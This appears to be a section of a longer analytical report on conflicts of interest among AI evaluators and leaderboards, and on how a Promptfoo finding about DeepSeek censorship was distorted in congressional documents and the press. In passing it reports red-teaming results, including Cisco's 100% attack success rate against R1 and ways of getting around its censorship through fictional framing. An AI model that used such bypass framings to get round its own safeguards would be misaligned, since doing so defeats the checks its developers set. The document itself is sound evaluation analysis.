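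NetScout also argued that Gartner had falsely advertised its research as objective. The court found too little evidence that the claim was false, and added that such claims are like "puffery", advertising so general that reasonable people don't rely on it. Gartner (2020) wrote that the case "has affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research", although the court hadn't ruled that the research was objective.

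### What this means for a buyer

Suppliers brought both cases, so neither settles what would happen if a buyer sued after choosing badly. The Connecticut court acknowledged that a different kind of plaintiff might do better, and cited a case in which investors had sued credit-rating agencies. But it doubted that the rules for rating securities should apply to product reviews, which it thought people generally understand to be subjective. Gartner also disclaims all warranties about the accuracy, completeness or adequacy of its research. A buyer would probably need to show that Gartner had lied about something specific, rather than just made a poor recommendation.

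Security companies may have less legal protection because they make more specific claims. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived a lawsuit against the security company Malwarebytes, which had labelled a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat". According to *The fact/opinion divide* (2023), a lower court had dismissed those labels as opinion, but the appeals court disagreed, with one judge dissenting. The appeals court did accept that "potentially unwanted program" was opinion. By this reasoning, a statement that 50 out of 50 attacks succeeded is even easier to treat as fact. The law may therefore encourage evaluators to be vague, because the precision that helps readers check a claim also makes it easier to sue over.

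Gartner tells buyers to treat a Magic Quadrant only as a starting point. A buyer that needs an enforceable promise about security should ask the supplier to put one in the contract.

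## Who pays the evaluators, and whether payment changes results

Gartner earns most of its revenue from companies that buy technology, and those customers want accurate rankings. Other evaluators have greater conflicts of interest. An evaluator may have customers among the developers it ranks, or sell a remedy for the faults it reports. Its investors may own shares in a developer, or a developer may own it. These conflicts are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that one has changed a result, and the best evidence comes from outside AI.

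### Developers as customers

Arena went from no revenue to a great deal in under a year. It earned nothing in its first two and a half years, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile of the company. It launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025, and its investor Felicis later described the service as "now used by the world's leading model developers". On 29 June 2026 the chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, announced that revenue had passed a rate of $100 million a year. Arena's valuation rose too, as Sacra and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) report:

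| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | none |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

Arena's $100 million in annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it was earning about $8 million a month. Constantin reports that this income depends on how much customers use the service and doesn't recur automatically. Sacra adds that developers pay by the number of battles in each evaluation. A developer that disliked its ranking could presumably spend less the next month without cancelling anything, which makes Arena more dependent on its customers' goodwill than long contracts would.

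A leaderboard with only a few large customers depends even more on each of them. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the leaderboard company Design Arena reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mostly from a small number of business customers. Leading AI developers pay it for private evaluations, user preference data, diagnostic analysis and launch-day benchmarking. If ten developers (an invented number) supplied all of that revenue in equal shares, losing one would cost Design Arena $6 million a year, a tenth of its revenue.

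When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised that "a sizable portion" of its sampling would always go to public and open-source models, but it gave no number. A number would be useful because visitors cast a limited number of votes, and developers' paid battles use up some of them.

Payment can also help a developer outrank equally good competitors even if Arena follows its rules and keeps its promises. LMArena advertises that developers use the feedback they buy to improve their models, and Cohere's training experiment suggests that Arena data could work well for this. A developer that buys a lot of feedback can probably climb the ranking by learning visitors' tastes, on top of anything it gains from private testing. Arena offers flexible pricing to non-profit groups and makers of open-weight models, which should narrow the gap between rich and poor developers, but paying customers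 could still have an advantage.

### Remedies, investors and owners

Companies that sell AI security products have an incentive to report poor safety results, because those results help them sell. Their findings can still be right. Cisco and Enkrypt AI, which both sell such products, reported poor safety results for DeepSeek's models, and later US government tests supported their findings.

Among investors, Menlo Ventures has the clearest conflict of interest, since it owns part of Anthropic and publishes the survey that ranks Anthropic first. Andreessen Horowitz's conflict is less direct. It has invested in Vals AI and in all three of Arena's funding rounds. *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025), which announced the May 2025 investment, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that evaluate their models on Arena. It doesn't mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in xAI a year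 earlier, although the page links to a list of the firm's investments. It does list "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" as one of the challenges Arena would face.

Arena's later investors also have ties to AI companies. Lightspeed, which co-led the October 2026 round, led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in 2025. The investment arms of Salesforce and Dell, which both sell AI products, joined the October round.

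An Arena investor's stake in a developer is probably the least worrying conflict at Arena. The investor would gain if Arena ranked that developer higher, but it would lose if people stopped trusting Arena, and a minority shareholder doesn't control how votes are counted. Menlo is different because the investor writes the survey itself. Andreessen Horowitz raises a subtler worry because it invests in both Arena and Vals AI. Competing evaluators have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, and an investor in both would prefer that they didn't.

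The most direct conflict of interest arises when a developer buys an evaluator. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used to find and fix weaknesses in AI systems (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, which makes commercial sense because those businesses need to test their agents.

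But Promptfoo had also published security analyses of other developers' models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under OpenAI's ownership, it would have a conflict of interest when it praised an OpenAI model or criticized a competitor's. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to keep building Promptfoo's open-source tools but made no commitment about published analyses of competitors' models. The tools are less of a concern than the reports because anyone can read the code and run the same test.

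Meta, which develops AI models, also owns part of a company that ranks them. In June 2025 it invested in Scale AI at a valuation that Sacra puts at $29 billion. Scale supplies labelled data for training models and runs public leaderboards. Three months later it added SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of contributors in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that the voters are unpaid but get free access to leading models.

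### When shading a result pays

Suppose an evaluator is tempted to shade a result, which means making it a little kinder to a customer than the evidence supports. Doing so is profitable on average when

F > p × L

where F is the extra fees it would earn, p is the chance that someone detects the shading, and L is what the evaluator would lose if that happened.

Suppose an evaluator could keep a customer worth $2 million by inflating a score, but would lose $30 million in business if exposed. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so inflating the score is profitable. At 10%, the expected loss rises to $3 million and the evaluator does better by scoring honestly. The break-even probability is the customer's value divided by the loss from exposure (F/L), or about 6.7%.

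Reputation is therefore enough to keep an evaluator honest when it has a lot to lose and readers have a reasonable chance of catching it shading results. Arena has a lot to lose because its investors valued it at around 30 times its annual revenue, so most of its value depends on growth that a scandal could stop. If exposure halved the $3.1 billion valuation, L would be about $1.5 billion. Shading a result for a customer worth $10 million (another invented number) would then be profitable only if the chance of detection were below about 0.65%. Arena's argument that dishonesty would ruin it is fairly convincing when the dishonesty is outright fraud.

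The argument is weaker for small distortions. With 3,000 votes, the random error in an Arena rating is about 6 points, so an outsider who collected a fresh set of votes couldn't tell whether a 5-point boost came from favouritism or chance. Five points can still decide which model comes first, so a boost that small may be worth almost as much to a customer as a much larger one.

An evaluator can lose its reputation only once, so its expected loss grows more slowly than the number of results it shades. In the earlier example, shading a result for one $2 million customer carried a 10% chance of a $30 million loss, so the expected loss of $3 million exceeded the gain. If the evaluator has ten such customers and shades all ten results, it brings in $20 million. The chance that someone detects at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so the expected loss is about $19.5 million, slightly less than the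 gain. This calculation assumes that each detection is independent and that a bigger scandal costs no more than a small one. Neither is quite true, but an evaluator that has already shaded several results has less to fear from shading another.

The analysts who decide rankings may also have different interests from the company they work for. NetScout's lawsuit showed that Gartner had judged its analysts' performance partly on the revenue they brought in. An analyst gets some of the benefit of a lenient ranking through the chance of a better review, while shareholders bear most of the loss if the leniency is discovered.

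For a company that sells guardrails, F is the extra sales from an alarming report. L is probably small, because few customers would leave a security company for worrying too much. The chance of detection matters more here, and it depends on whether the company publishes enough detail for others to repeat the attacks. Others could at least try to repeat Cisco's test of R1, but Enkrypt AI disclosed too little about its own test for that.

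Bias is often not a calculated decision, though the discussion above treats it as one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such an auditor might never weigh the fees against the risk of exposure, and fear of exposure would do little to restrain someone who sincerely thinks the result is fair.

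### What credit ratings show

Credit-rating agencies are a useful comparison because some charge the companies they rate and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake. Two agencies might disagree because they use different methods, but that disagreement wouldn't obviously grow with the money involved.

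Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made by bundling loans together. An internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The surveillance team may have had other advantages, such as newer information, so the findings don't prove that commercial pressure caused the errors. But they suggest that the agency could have produced more accurate ratings than the ones it sold.

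A researcher could make Strobl and Xia's comparison for AI, because developers pay Arena while technology buyers provide most of Gartner's revenue. But Arena and Gartner evaluate such different things that it might be better to compare two benchmark companies with similar tests and different customers. Either way, the researcher would need to know how much each developer spends.

Bad AI rankings are probably harder to detect than bad credit ratings. A borrower eventually repays its debt or defaults, and a string of defaults among top-rated bonds embarrasses the agency that rated them. No comparable event reveals that a chatbot ranked first should have been fourth. However, a rating agency's staff can be lenient in an individual case, whereas Arena calculates its ratings from votes with a published formula. Arena's discretion is mostly in the rules, such as which votes to discard and how often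 to show each model. Using those rules to favour one customer would usually help or hurt other developers too, and some of them would complain.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues' own study is much stronger evidence, because they changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effect. They worked with the environmental regulator in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had had to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

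The formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which for most of them was less than the researchers' estimate of what a proper audit cost. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

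The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and 3ie, a research funder that supported the study, gives the number in the new system as 233. The rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the plants in the new system, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
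- They had an independent technical agency repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because barely compliant plants attracted less attention than spotless ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully when their income did not depend on the plant.

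Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction in emissions. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The study's four authors all belong to J-PAL, a research network, so its account isn't independent. The same account reports that in 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits whom.

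The researchers made the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one mattered. They have some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The trial doesn't prove that a central fund works by itself, without anyone checking the results.

The trial's methods would suit some AI evaluations better than others. They would work well for attack tests, because a second tester could repeat a random sample of a company's attacks on the same model, with the same settings and the same judge, much as the agency in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Votes are harder to check because new visitors bring different prompts and tastes. A supplier's rating for "Completeness of Vision" seems very hard to check independently.

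The 29% rate of false reports would be a poor estimate for Arena, a famous company with a multi-billion-dollar valuation at risk. Gujarat's auditors competed hard on price, and plants could shop around for a convenient report. The trial is a better guide to what might happen if a law required every developer to hire an evaluator and dozens of little-known firms competed for the work. A pass mark would increase the temptation to distort results, since a small change could turn a failure into a pass. Researchers could look for this by checking whether suspiciously many scores fell just on the passing side of the mark.

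Developers also face less compulsion than the plants did. Gujarat could shut down a plant that failed to submit an audit and cut off its water and electricity. If no regulator has similar power over developers, one that disliked its randomly assigned evaluator could refuse to cooperate. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Has payment moved an AI ranking?

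*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the best-known evidence that Arena treated some developers better than others, but it can't show that payment was the reason. Singh and colleagues published it in April 2025, five months before Arena began selling evaluations, so the large developers had their advantages while Arena had no revenue. A likelier explanation is that Arena's free chat service needs popular models to attract visitors. That gives Arena a reason to please large developers even if they pay nothing, and paid contracts add another.

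The NetScout case comes closer to testing whether payment affects rankings, but it concerned network-monitoring tools, and NetScout's expert found no clear link between suppliers' spending and their ranks. Enkrypt AI has reported on AI21 Labs, one of its customers. That relationship gave it a motive to be lenient but doesn't establish whether the reports were lenient. None of these cases shows that payment changed an AI ranking.

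Someone with access to Arena's customer records could investigate this directly. They would use other tests to predict each model's Arena rating, then record how far the actual rating was above or below the prediction before and after the developer became a customer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers' models beat the predictions by 5 points before the customers began paying and by 20 points afterwards, while other developers' models went from 5 points to 8. The apparent effect of payment would be 12 points, which is the customers' gain of 15 minus the others' gain of 3.

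Even if Arena's customers did unusually well in its ratings, that wouldn't prove Arena had adjusted scores in their favor. Developers may buy evaluations when they are preparing a particularly good model, and the feedback they buy can help them please voters. To separate these effects, Arena could hold back a random half of a customer's data for a few months, or let outsiders recalculate the ratings from complete voting records. If outsiders got the same ratings and customers still did unusually well, the advantage would have to come from the feedback, private testing or the rules on who gets votes. People choosing which model to buy would want to know about any of these, even though none would involve falsified scores.

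### What disclosure leaves unsolved

In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) disclose far more than most commercial evaluators do. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, gives models 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, databases and software tools. It ranks eleven systems from other companies, some of which compete with Iterate.ai.

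The paper states that Iterate.ai paid for the study, including $245.99 to run the models, and that no supplier provided credits, discounts or early access. It also discloses that the researchers did not notify the companies they ranked or offer them a chance to reply, and that OpenAI's tools helped check the code and edit the paper. The ranking includes several OpenAI models but none of Iterate.ai's own systems.

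Stenstrom and colleagues also acknowledge how little this solves, writing that their commercial conflict of interest "cannot be mitigated by design." Iterate.ai wrote the tasks and the correct answers, and developed them against its own systems, so the tests may favor products that work like its own. Leaving its products out of the ranking doesn't remove that bias. Readers who know about the conflict still can't tell which systems' scores to adjust, or by how much.

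One of their results shows how much an evaluator's choice of hosting company can matter. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B through three such companies, which run the model on their computers and charge for access, and it scored 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27. The host with the lowest score rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed thirteen, and the host with the middle score cut off very long answers. These were single runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, an evaluator that wanted to embarrass Alibaba could have published the lowest score under the model's name, and a funding disclosure wouldn't have revealed the host's image limit.

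Describing the hosts was therefore more useful than naming the funder. In the inequality, a funding statement leaves F and L unchanged and raises p only if it prompts someone to check the work. Details of the method raise p directly, because other people can use them to see where to look. Stenstrom and colleagues publish their procedure, scoring rules and some worked examples, but keep the real tasks and answers secret. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of developers' training data, as it does for Vals AI, but it also makes the results, in their word, "unfalsifiable" by readers.

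The paper does not name the host used for the run that scored 68.27, because the host's public terms prohibit benchmarking. As a result, nobody outside Iterate.ai can repeat that run. Anyone who distrusts the company can test its published procedure on a different set of tasks, but that would not check the eleven scores.

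## How a company's test result becomes a fact in policy

Legislators seldom test AI models themselves, so they describe a model's behaviour using someone else's results. Even a sound result can mislead by the time it has passed through a report, a press release and a few newspapers. The claim that DeepSeek censors 85% of its chatbot's answers is easy to trace because every document in the chain is public.

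### One number in eight documents

Promptfoo, the testing company that OpenAI later agreed to buy, published the figure on 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1. Webster, Promptfoo's chief executive, explained in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* that the company wrote some questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution, then generated more like them. This produced 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic, all chosen because they were "likely to be censored by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

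R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Promptfoo noticed that on sensitive subjects the model often skipped this step and went straight to a patriotic statement. Promptfoo's software therefore counted a reply as censored whenever the reasoning was missing. That happened on 1,156 prompts, exactly 85% of the total.

This shortcut takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it can err in both directions. A reply may lack reasoning for some other reason, and R1 could also reason at length and then repeat the party line. Webster also gave no results for other models, though he promised to test American ones next. Some of the prompts needed that comparison. For example, one asked how to get around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, which another developer's model might also have refused to answer.

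The bigger limitation is that the 85% largely measures how well Promptfoo guessed what DeepSeek would censor. Webster wrote that the prompts R1 did answer were "generally not China-specific enough". Removing them would have brought the figure close to 100%, and adding milder questions would have lowered it.

The Washington Times (2025) reported the test the next day and mistook the number of censored prompts for the total number of prompts. Eleven weeks later, on 16 April, the House Select Committee on the CCP used the figure in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, citing Promptfoo's post in note 23. The committee announced the report in a press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

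Taipei Times (2025) then covered the report. The Indian news agency ANI rewrote that story, and The Tribune published ANI's version as *US House Committee finds 85% of DeepSeek AI chatbot replies filtered*. Taiwan News also covered the report, as did Huot-Marchand (2025) in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, for the website Tech Policy Press.

| Source | Wording | 85% of what |
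|---|---|---|
| Webster | "about 85% of this dataset is censored by DeepSeek" | Promptfoo's 1,360 prompts |
| The Washington Times | "asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions and the program rejected 85%" | 1,156 questions |
| Committee's report | "topics deemed politically sensitive by the CCP in 85% of cases" | Replies on sensitive topics |
| Committee's press release | "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated" | All replies, read literally |
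| Taipei Times | "up to 85 percent of responses" | All replies |
| The Tribune | "approximately 85 per cent of the replies generated" | All replies |
| Taiwan News | "more than 85% of Taiwan-related content" | Material about Taiwan |
| Huot-Marchand | "85% of its responses were censored or contained misinformation" | Replies on sensitive issues |

The committee's report stays fairly close to the original, but it credits the CCP with a list of topics that Promptfoo drew up, and it attributes the result to "the DeepSeek chatbot" when Promptfoo tested the R1 model through another company's service. The press release is much less accurate. It changes "about" to "more than" and no longer limits the figure to sensitive topics. A careful reader might guess that the limit still applied, but The Tribune's headline shows how easily others missed it. So the committee itself made the most damaging change,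 between two documents it issued on the same day.

Huot-Marchand kept the limit but added a claim about misinformation, which Promptfoo hadn't measured. Promptfoo's name no longer appeared, so anyone reading The Tribune would have thought that the committee itself had tested DeepSeek.

Losing the denominator makes an enormous difference. Suppose that 1% of the questions people ask DeepSeek are politically sensitive (an invented figure). If DeepSeek censors 85% of those and nothing else, the share of all its replies that it censors is

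0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085

or 0.85%, about one reply in 118. Even if it also blocked 1% of ordinary questions, the total would be under 2%. The press release would be literally true only if nearly everyone who used DeepSeek asked it about Chinese politics. This doesn't make the censorship harmless, since someone who asks about the Tiananmen Square massacre is no better informed because other people are asking for recipes. But it does mean that the typical user would almost never encounter it.

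### Does the finding hold up?

Peer-reviewed research supports the basic finding but gives a lower number. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, and counted a short reply with a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal.

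When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while the non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were "completely inaccurate", meaning they left out the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate, because another Chinese model, BaiChuan, refused 60% of the questions but had an inaccuracy rate of only 8%. DeepSeek therefore failed to give the basic facts between 50% and 58% of the time, depending on whether the 22% is a share of all replies or only of those that weren't refusals.

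Milder questions and a different way of counting refusals could explain why this is lower than Promptfoo's 85%. Pan and Xu published all 145 of their questions, which begin "Please tell me about" and cover topics such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and China's law against domestic violence. A long patriotic speech with no apology, like the one Promptfoo quoted, probably wouldn't have met their definition of a refusal. Language is unlikely to explain the difference, because the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, and the prompt Promptfoo quoted is in English.

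Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, the gap should have appeared there too. The researchers caution that their study can't prove that government regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused only 10% of the questions. That fits the regulation explanation, but the model's academic origins may also have contributed to its low refusal rate.

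The committee was therefore right that DeepSeek censors political answers far more than the American models do. A second peer-reviewed study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, also found evidence of censorship bias in every model it covered. But the contrast with American models may be less clear-cut than the committee suggested. Fortune (2026) reported evidence that China's control of information may also affect US-built models, though it reported no sign that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them.

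The committee had weaker evidence for its claim about DeepSeek's motives. It called the censorship "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China). Webster, its source for the 85% figure, had guessed almost the opposite, that DeepSeek "did the bare minimum necessary to satisfy CCP controls". He thought so because the censorship was crude, easy to detect and easy to get around, often just by setting the same question in North Korea or asking for a novel. *DeepSeek Unmasked* does not mention his guess, though it is no better proven than the committee's.

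### The committee's other commercial sources

Six of the report's 43 notes cite companies that sell security products or market research (notes 10, 11, 23, 31, 32 and 34), and three more cite news stories about such companies' findings (notes 8, 17 and 22). The committee also credits Graphika, which analyses social media, with a finding about Chinese accounts that promoted DeepSeek, but gives no note for it.

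The oddest note is 11, which follows the statement that DeepSeek, "by its own admission", sends users' data to China. It cites DeepSeek's privacy policy, which supports the statement, and Cisco's test of whether R1 would answer harmful requests. Cisco's post contains nothing about where DeepSeek stores data. The committee never mentions the 100% attack success rate that Cisco found, although it might have helped the committee's argument. Someone apparently wanted a second source and chose one with DeepSeek and security in the title.

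The citation in note 10 is partly right. The committee wrote that DeepSeek collects chat history, device details "and even the way a person types", and cited NowSecure (2025), which had analyzed DeepSeek's iPhone app. NowSecure found that the app collects a lot of information about the device, but its post doesn't mention typing. That detail probably came from DeepSeek's privacy policy.

Note 22 cites the same research through a story on the technology site BGR. The committee wrote that DeepSeek "sends much of its data without meaningful security measures". NowSecure's detailed account is narrower, referring to "some mobile app registration and device data". In its list of the addresses the app contacts, the ones that handle chats use encrypted connections, and the two unencrypted ones belong to a service that profiles devices. NowSecure is partly to blame for the confusion, because its summary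 says only that the app transmits "sensitive data" unencrypted. It also had a commercial interest. Krebs on Security (2025) describes it as a company that helps clients screen mobile apps for threats, and NowSecure's own post recommends monitoring apps and invites readers to get in touch.

Notes 8 and 17 lead to Feroot Security, a Canadian company that found code on DeepSeek's web login page linking to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company barred from operating in the United States. The evidence is better here. *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, examined the code at the Associated Press's request and both confirmed the link. But nobody saw any data go to China Mobile during test logins in North America, and nobody had examined the mobile app.

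The committee was inconsistent about this. It conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", which implies that some data had been sent. Yet it also wrote that DeepSeek "ensures that Americans' data is stored and transmitted" through networks the Chinese government controls. Reardon thought the link was probably active for some users or login methods, so the committee may be right about some people, but its evidence doesn't support the claim about Americans in general.

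The last three notes cite SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry to subscribers. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to "around 50,000" of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had bought 10,000 older chips in 2021, before any export restrictions. The committee added these together and wrote that DeepSeek "has at least 60,000", although a sum of rough estimates isn't a minimum. The press release then described DeepSeek as "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". But according to *DeepSeek Debates*, DeepSeek and High-Flyer share the Hopper chips and use them for trading as well as research, so nobody had estimated how many were used to develop the model.

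None of these findings was invented, and most of the notes support at least part of their sentence. Not all the weak notes cite commercial evaluations. The committee's sentence about DeepSeek suppressing discussion of democracy and Taiwan has a note citing only Google's and OpenAI's documentation for their own safety settings. The finding that DeepSeek had copied American models relies partly on a letter from OpenAI, a direct competitor. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* objected that OpenAI had itself used material from across the web without permission. That is a fair complaint about hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong. The problem is that readers can check only the passage the committee quotes, because the letter is on file with the committee.

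### From findings to bans

One of the committee's recommendations was "a federal procurement prohibition on PRC-origin AI models", including a ban on using them on government devices. The prohibition would cover every Chinese developer, although nearly all the evidence is about one of them.

Much of the committee's commercial evidence isn't about models. NowSecure examined an app and Feroot examined a website. An agency could avoid both by running R1 on its own computers. NowSecure suggested doing this or using a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft, but warned that the censorship built into the model would remain. Promptfoo's test is therefore the committee's best commercial evidence for banning the models as well as the app, which makes it more important that people quote its figure correctly.

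Of the companies' findings, Feroot's has the clearest link to a bill. The Associated Press reported it on 5 February 2025, and the next day Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood announced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Gottheimer's office wrote in *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025) that "new research" had shown DeepSeek's code to be "directly linked to the Chinese Communist Party". It didn't name the research, but Fox Business' *House reps unveil bill banning DeepSeek from US government devices* identified it as Feroot's. Feroot had found code that "could send some user login information" to a telephone company owned by the Chinese state. Gottheimer's statement treated this as evidence that the party was "using DeepSeek to steal" Americans' data.

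The two congressmen then wrote to state governors to urge similar bans. LaHood's office published the letter in *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*. The letter again cites unnamed "recent research", but its wording is more careful in one respect, since it describes evidence that the party "could use" DeepSeek to steal data.

Whether the research caused the bill is less clear. Gottheimer told the Associated Press that the risk was "enough of an alarm" to justify an immediate ban (Manila Bulletin, *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*), and the timing suggests that Feroot's finding at least prompted the announcement. But Texas had already banned DeepSeek from government devices (Confino, 2025, *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices*), and Congress had passed a similar ban on TikTok. One of the committee's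 notes also cites a list of countries and agencies with bans dated 3 February, before Feroot or NowSecure published their findings. Many officials would probably have restricted a popular Chinese chatbot anyway, but the research gave them a specific reason to cite.

### "Closer to three months"

*DeepSeek Unmasked* opens by quoting an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive" who dismisses the idea that America leads China in AI by 18 months and puts the lead at "closer to three months". Huot-Marchand repeated this as a statement that China "is now only three months behind on the technology", correctly attributing it to the executive.

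The three-month estimate is harder to check than the 85% figure, which comes from a list of prompts that anyone can run. The estimate is one executive's opinion, and the committee didn't identify the executive's company or any test behind it. Readers therefore can't judge whether the executive had an interest in making the race look close. An American developer might have such an interest if it hoped for restrictions on Chinese competitors or for government support.

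An analyst can measure such a gap by choosing a test, finding the date on which an American model first reached a certain score, and counting the months until a Chinese model matched it. The answer depends heavily on those choices. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1, with comparable results, the following January, so by that comparison China was about four months behind. Patel and colleagues thought R1's results impressive but pointed out that it was worse than o1 in many cases, and that DeepSeek hadn't mentioned the benchmarks on which R1 didn't lead. OpenAI had also shared results for o3, a much stronger model, which R1 didn't match. By that comparison, China hadn't yet caught up, and nobody could know how long it would take.

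The three-month figure was therefore a reasonable guess about one kind of model in early 2025, but it is a poor basis for policy on AI as a whole. Patel and colleagues also expected that, over time, it would take longer for one model to match another's capabilities.

### How citations distort

When people shorten a finding, they tend to keep the number and drop the conditions that make it true, as happened with the limit to sensitive topics. They can drop comparisons just as easily. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that R1 didn't block any of Cisco's harmful prompts, but readers also need to know that another model in the same test did almost as badly.

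Expressions of doubt disappear too. Patel and colleagues wrote that they "believe" DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, which it shares with a hedge fund. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* states that the company "has a fleet" of them.

Some mistakes are plain copying errors. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reported Cisco's result for a model called "GPT 1.5 Pro", which seems to be two models' names run together. A reader who knows the field will notice that, but few would notice the error in GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*. It attributed the China Mobile link to DeepSeek's privacy policy, when Feroot had found it by deciphering code. This error makes the claim look stronger than it is, because a company's own admission is better evidence than an outsider's reading of its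 software.

Readers can also mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose a security company's test is three times as likely to report a fault when the fault exists as when it doesn't, and a reader initially thinks a fault is as likely as not. One positive test raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Four independent positive tests raise them to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. Four articles about the same test should leave the reader at 75%, but someone who doesn't trace the sources will feel almost certain. The committee's notes carry this risk because they cite NowSecure's research both directly and through BGR, and cite the Associated Press's Feroot story twice. Most of the articles added no confirmation of their own, though the two academics who checked Feroot's code did.

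The errors mostly made DeepSeek look worse, whereas carelessness alone should make it look better about as often. "About" became "more than", "around" became "at least", and "could" became "are using", though the Taipei Times' "up to" and the governors' letter are partial exceptions. This is only a handful of examples, but it fits the incentives. A politician announcing an investigation and an editor choosing a headline both want the more striking version, and neither loses much if it turns out to be wrong.

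### Using a source when nothing better exists

In the committee's defence, it had little else to cite. Pan and Xu submitted their paper in February 2025, and the journal accepted it in December, eight months after the committee's report. CAISI, the government's own testing centre, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September, covering censorship as well as security. Promptfoo had results eight days after R1's release, and later research broadly supported them. If legislators could cite only peer-reviewed work, they would have had almost nothing to say about R1 for most of the year.

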